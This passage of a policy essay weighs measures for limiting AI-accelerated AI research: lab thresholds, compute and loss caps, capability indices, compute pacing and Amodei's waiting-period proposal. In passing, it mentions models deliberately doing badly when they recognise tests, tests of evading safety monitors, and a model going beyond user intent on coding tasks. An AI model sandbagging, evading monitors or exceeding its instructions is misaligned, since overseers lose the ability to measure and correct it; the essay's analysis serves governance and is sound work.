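It is less clear what a company should do when it has plausibly crossed the threshold. METR's estimate for October was about two, but anything from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising. With a range that wide, neither Anthropic nor a regulator could prove which side of the threshold the company was on, so who has the burden of proof may matter more than the exact number.

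Outside reviewers can find errors in a developer's risk assessment and add evidence of their own, as METR did in an earlier review. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it that the conclusion was right. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. More importantly, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

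### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. An example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. The company requires stronger security at High, and at Critical it is supposed to stop development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

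OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none as High in self-improvement. By September, the company was describing its automated researcher as an "intern", a more junior position than the one in the definition of High for self-improvement.

That placement is defensible, since even in November OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and that failure rate would be unacceptable in a mid-career engineer. But agents can run a hundred experiments overnight and an engineer can't, so OpenAI has considerable room for judgement when it compares the two.

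The two companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. Anthropic's is a doubling of its pace, while the second test for OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's framework has no direct equivalent to a doubling, so two companies with equally useful AI could report different levels of risk.

### Training compute in law

Governments have mostly judged risk by the amount of compute used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above that threshold must publish safety information when they release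 one and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but neither law limits how capable a model may be.

Developers and governments can use compute as a yardstick without first agreeing on a test of intelligence. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins, and an inspector can check the figure against chips and electricity bills.

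California's definition of a frontier model requires more than 10^26 operations of training compute, but better methods produce an equally capable model with less. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, so they fall outside the definition. The company itself is probably still covered, because one model above the threshold is enough, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models are above it. But the duties tied to releasing a frontier model would not apply to the models below the threshold.

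The European threshold still covers a model trained with about 7 × 10^25 operations, Nesov's estimate for Opus 4, but it may not for long. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. At the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han measured with small public models, the same reduction would take about three and a half years. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it. Lowering the threshold would account for more efficient training methods, but it would also bring in weaker models from developers who use compute less efficiently.

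A developer could also try to stay below a threshold by training a small model on a larger one's output and counting only the small model's compute. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which makes this harder in Europe.

International agreements could be weakened more than these laws. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal in which developers would publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, unwatched clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another LessWrong user concludes that secret projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods give a threefold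 gain, reproducing it still takes 10^26 operations.

That means about 26,000 modern chips, by the rough figures used earlier for a 90-day run, and that many would be hard to hide. Another tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce the number to 2,600, drawing about 5 megawatts. Nesov's reply is a good argument that inspectors could still find such a project today, but a much weaker argument that they could keep doing so under an agreement meant to last several years.

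### Limits based on loss

A developer can use better methods to get around a limit on compute but not a limit on pretraining loss, because better methods lower the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a commentator, Tenobrus, who prefers a limit on loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, although Davidmanheim notes that OpenAI staff quickly said they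 were not making a specific proposal.

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but opposes using them to set a limit, partly because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Such a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable but had a higher loss. In Kaplan's view, a low loss is therefore a sign of a capable model, but a high loss does not rule one out. According to Faisal, Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining with smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Kaplan's last objection is that developers can change the loss figure by altering the training setup or the test format.

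A cap would tempt a company to make its model look worse than it is, rather than better as usual. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it would surely be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities the company cares about. For example, a developer could leave some of the text most similar to the test out of the training data. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks most other measures are even easier to manipulate.

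The difference in tokenizers between companies is a less serious problem than the omission of reinforcement learning. Suppose two models compress a text equally well, but the second splits it into 20% more tokens. If the first has a loss of 0.84 per token, the second has a loss of 0.70. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second developer but let the first keep improving its model. The parties could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text, which an outside body would have to keep secret so that nobody could train on it.

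### Capability indices

Kaplan would rather combine a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Unlike loss, the capability index reflects the gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

Before a large training run, developers can forecast a model's loss more easily than its capabilities, which they can only measure properly once the model exists. By the time a company discovers that a model has crossed a limit, someone could already steal it or use it internally. A capability index also omits abilities that nobody has built a test for, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

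A company could keep a model's test score under a cap by giving it a small thinking budget or a poor harness. The effect could be large, since a better harness nearly doubled GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC games. A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, and Pachocki expects models to become still more aware that they are being tested.

Another drawback of Anthropic's index is that most of its benchmarks are internal. Keeping the tests private prevents others from training on them, but it also means outsiders can't check the score. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures.

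The tests of monitor evasion would measure whether people could catch a model that misbehaved, which capability scores don't measure. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended on coding tasks, although it rarely did so. Such behavior matters a great deal in a model that helps build its successor, regardless of the model's capability score.

### Measuring the research directly

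The concern is that AI will speed up AI research, so it makes sense to measure the speedup. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute.

AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much AI speeds it up. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's merged code when the company estimated its speed-up at less than twofold. A company could also lower the share it reports by having a person approve each step and counting those steps as human work.

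In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose limiting the share of compute a company spends on improving capabilities. Each company would log what its chips do and which user, model and data are involved. People and AI classifiers would sort the entries into capabilities work and everything else. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In their example, capabilities work takes 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it. The company would still earn money from many of the freed chips by using them to serve customers.

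Unlike limits on finished models, this approach covers experiments as well as training runs. A company barred from training a stronger model can keep discovering better methods and then make a large jump when the limit is lifted. It has less opportunity to do so if it lacks the chips for experiments.

Dean and Larsen also describe how companies could cheat. A company could label capabilities work as safety research, run it on somebody else's chips, or train on its customers' conversations, so that compute used to serve customers also helps improve the model. Dean and Larsen do not consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

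A fixed cap on the share of compute used for capabilities also allows more capabilities work as companies buy chips. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of its compute in 13 months will equal about 66% of what it has today. Progress would still be slower than without the cap, but anyone who wanted to hold down the absolute pace would have to keep lowering the cap.

### Amodei's proposal

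Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

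- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
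- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay.

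Cotra's formula gives a rough idea of what such a wait would do. Suppose AI makes research labour 7.7 times as fast, which doubles overall progress, and suppose this help grows by 23% a month, the rate needed to keep progress at that pace. A wait means working with older, less helpful models:

| Wait | Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of efficiency gains | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 times | 2.8 times | 2.0 times the old pace |
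| 14 days | 7.0 times | 2.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 60 days | 5.1 times | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 90 days | 4.2 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's current wait does little to reduce the acceleration, while a 90-day wait would remove about 40% of it. The true effect could be smaller, since companies already spend some time testing a model before relying on it. The effect could also grow over time, because slower progress now means less helpful models later.

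The effect of a waiting period for much stronger models depends heavily on how the law defines "much stronger." Nesov thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining existing models and release successive versions. If no single version is significantly better than the last, a company could improve its models a great deal without ever triggering the wait. To prevent this, the law would have to require comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, which again raises all the difficulties of measuring capability.

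### Critics of pacing

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company is using regulation to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic does have a commercial interest here, because it can easily afford evaluators and lawyers, and an industry-wide speed limit would make it harder for a rival to overtake a leading company. But a rule that delays the use of much stronger models hurts the companies that have them the most. The charge is a good reason for Congress to have someone other than Anthropic write the details, but it doesn't show that the risk is imaginary.

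Others think the plan is far too weak. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules. Mowshowitz writes that full recursive self-improvement on the present schedule would probably kill everyone, and points out that "we could stop the labs". Stein-Perlman objects to the promise to resume, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that going further is safe, and a limit tied to such evidence might last indefinitely or end without it. But Stein-Perlman favours waiting periods, ranking them second only to caps on compute.

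Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His plan therefore includes tighter controls on chip exports to China and better protection of trade secrets. Anthropic's disclosure about training compute somewhat weakens this part of his argument. If strong models need fewer chips than outsiders thought, export controls will hold a rival back less, and stolen methods will be more useful.

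Among sceptics of rapid acceleration, Naam doubts that automated research will lead to an intelligence explosion, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to give society decades to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments make institutions more resilient than restrict the technology. If the sceptics are right, a slowdown would postpone benefits for little gain in safety. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by that estimate even a delay of a few months would harm many patients.

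This objection applies less to the waiting period than to a pause, because the waiting period restricts only one use of a new model. A company could still sell the model to hospitals and drug developers while it waited.

The president could also veto any such law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority in each house required to override a veto.
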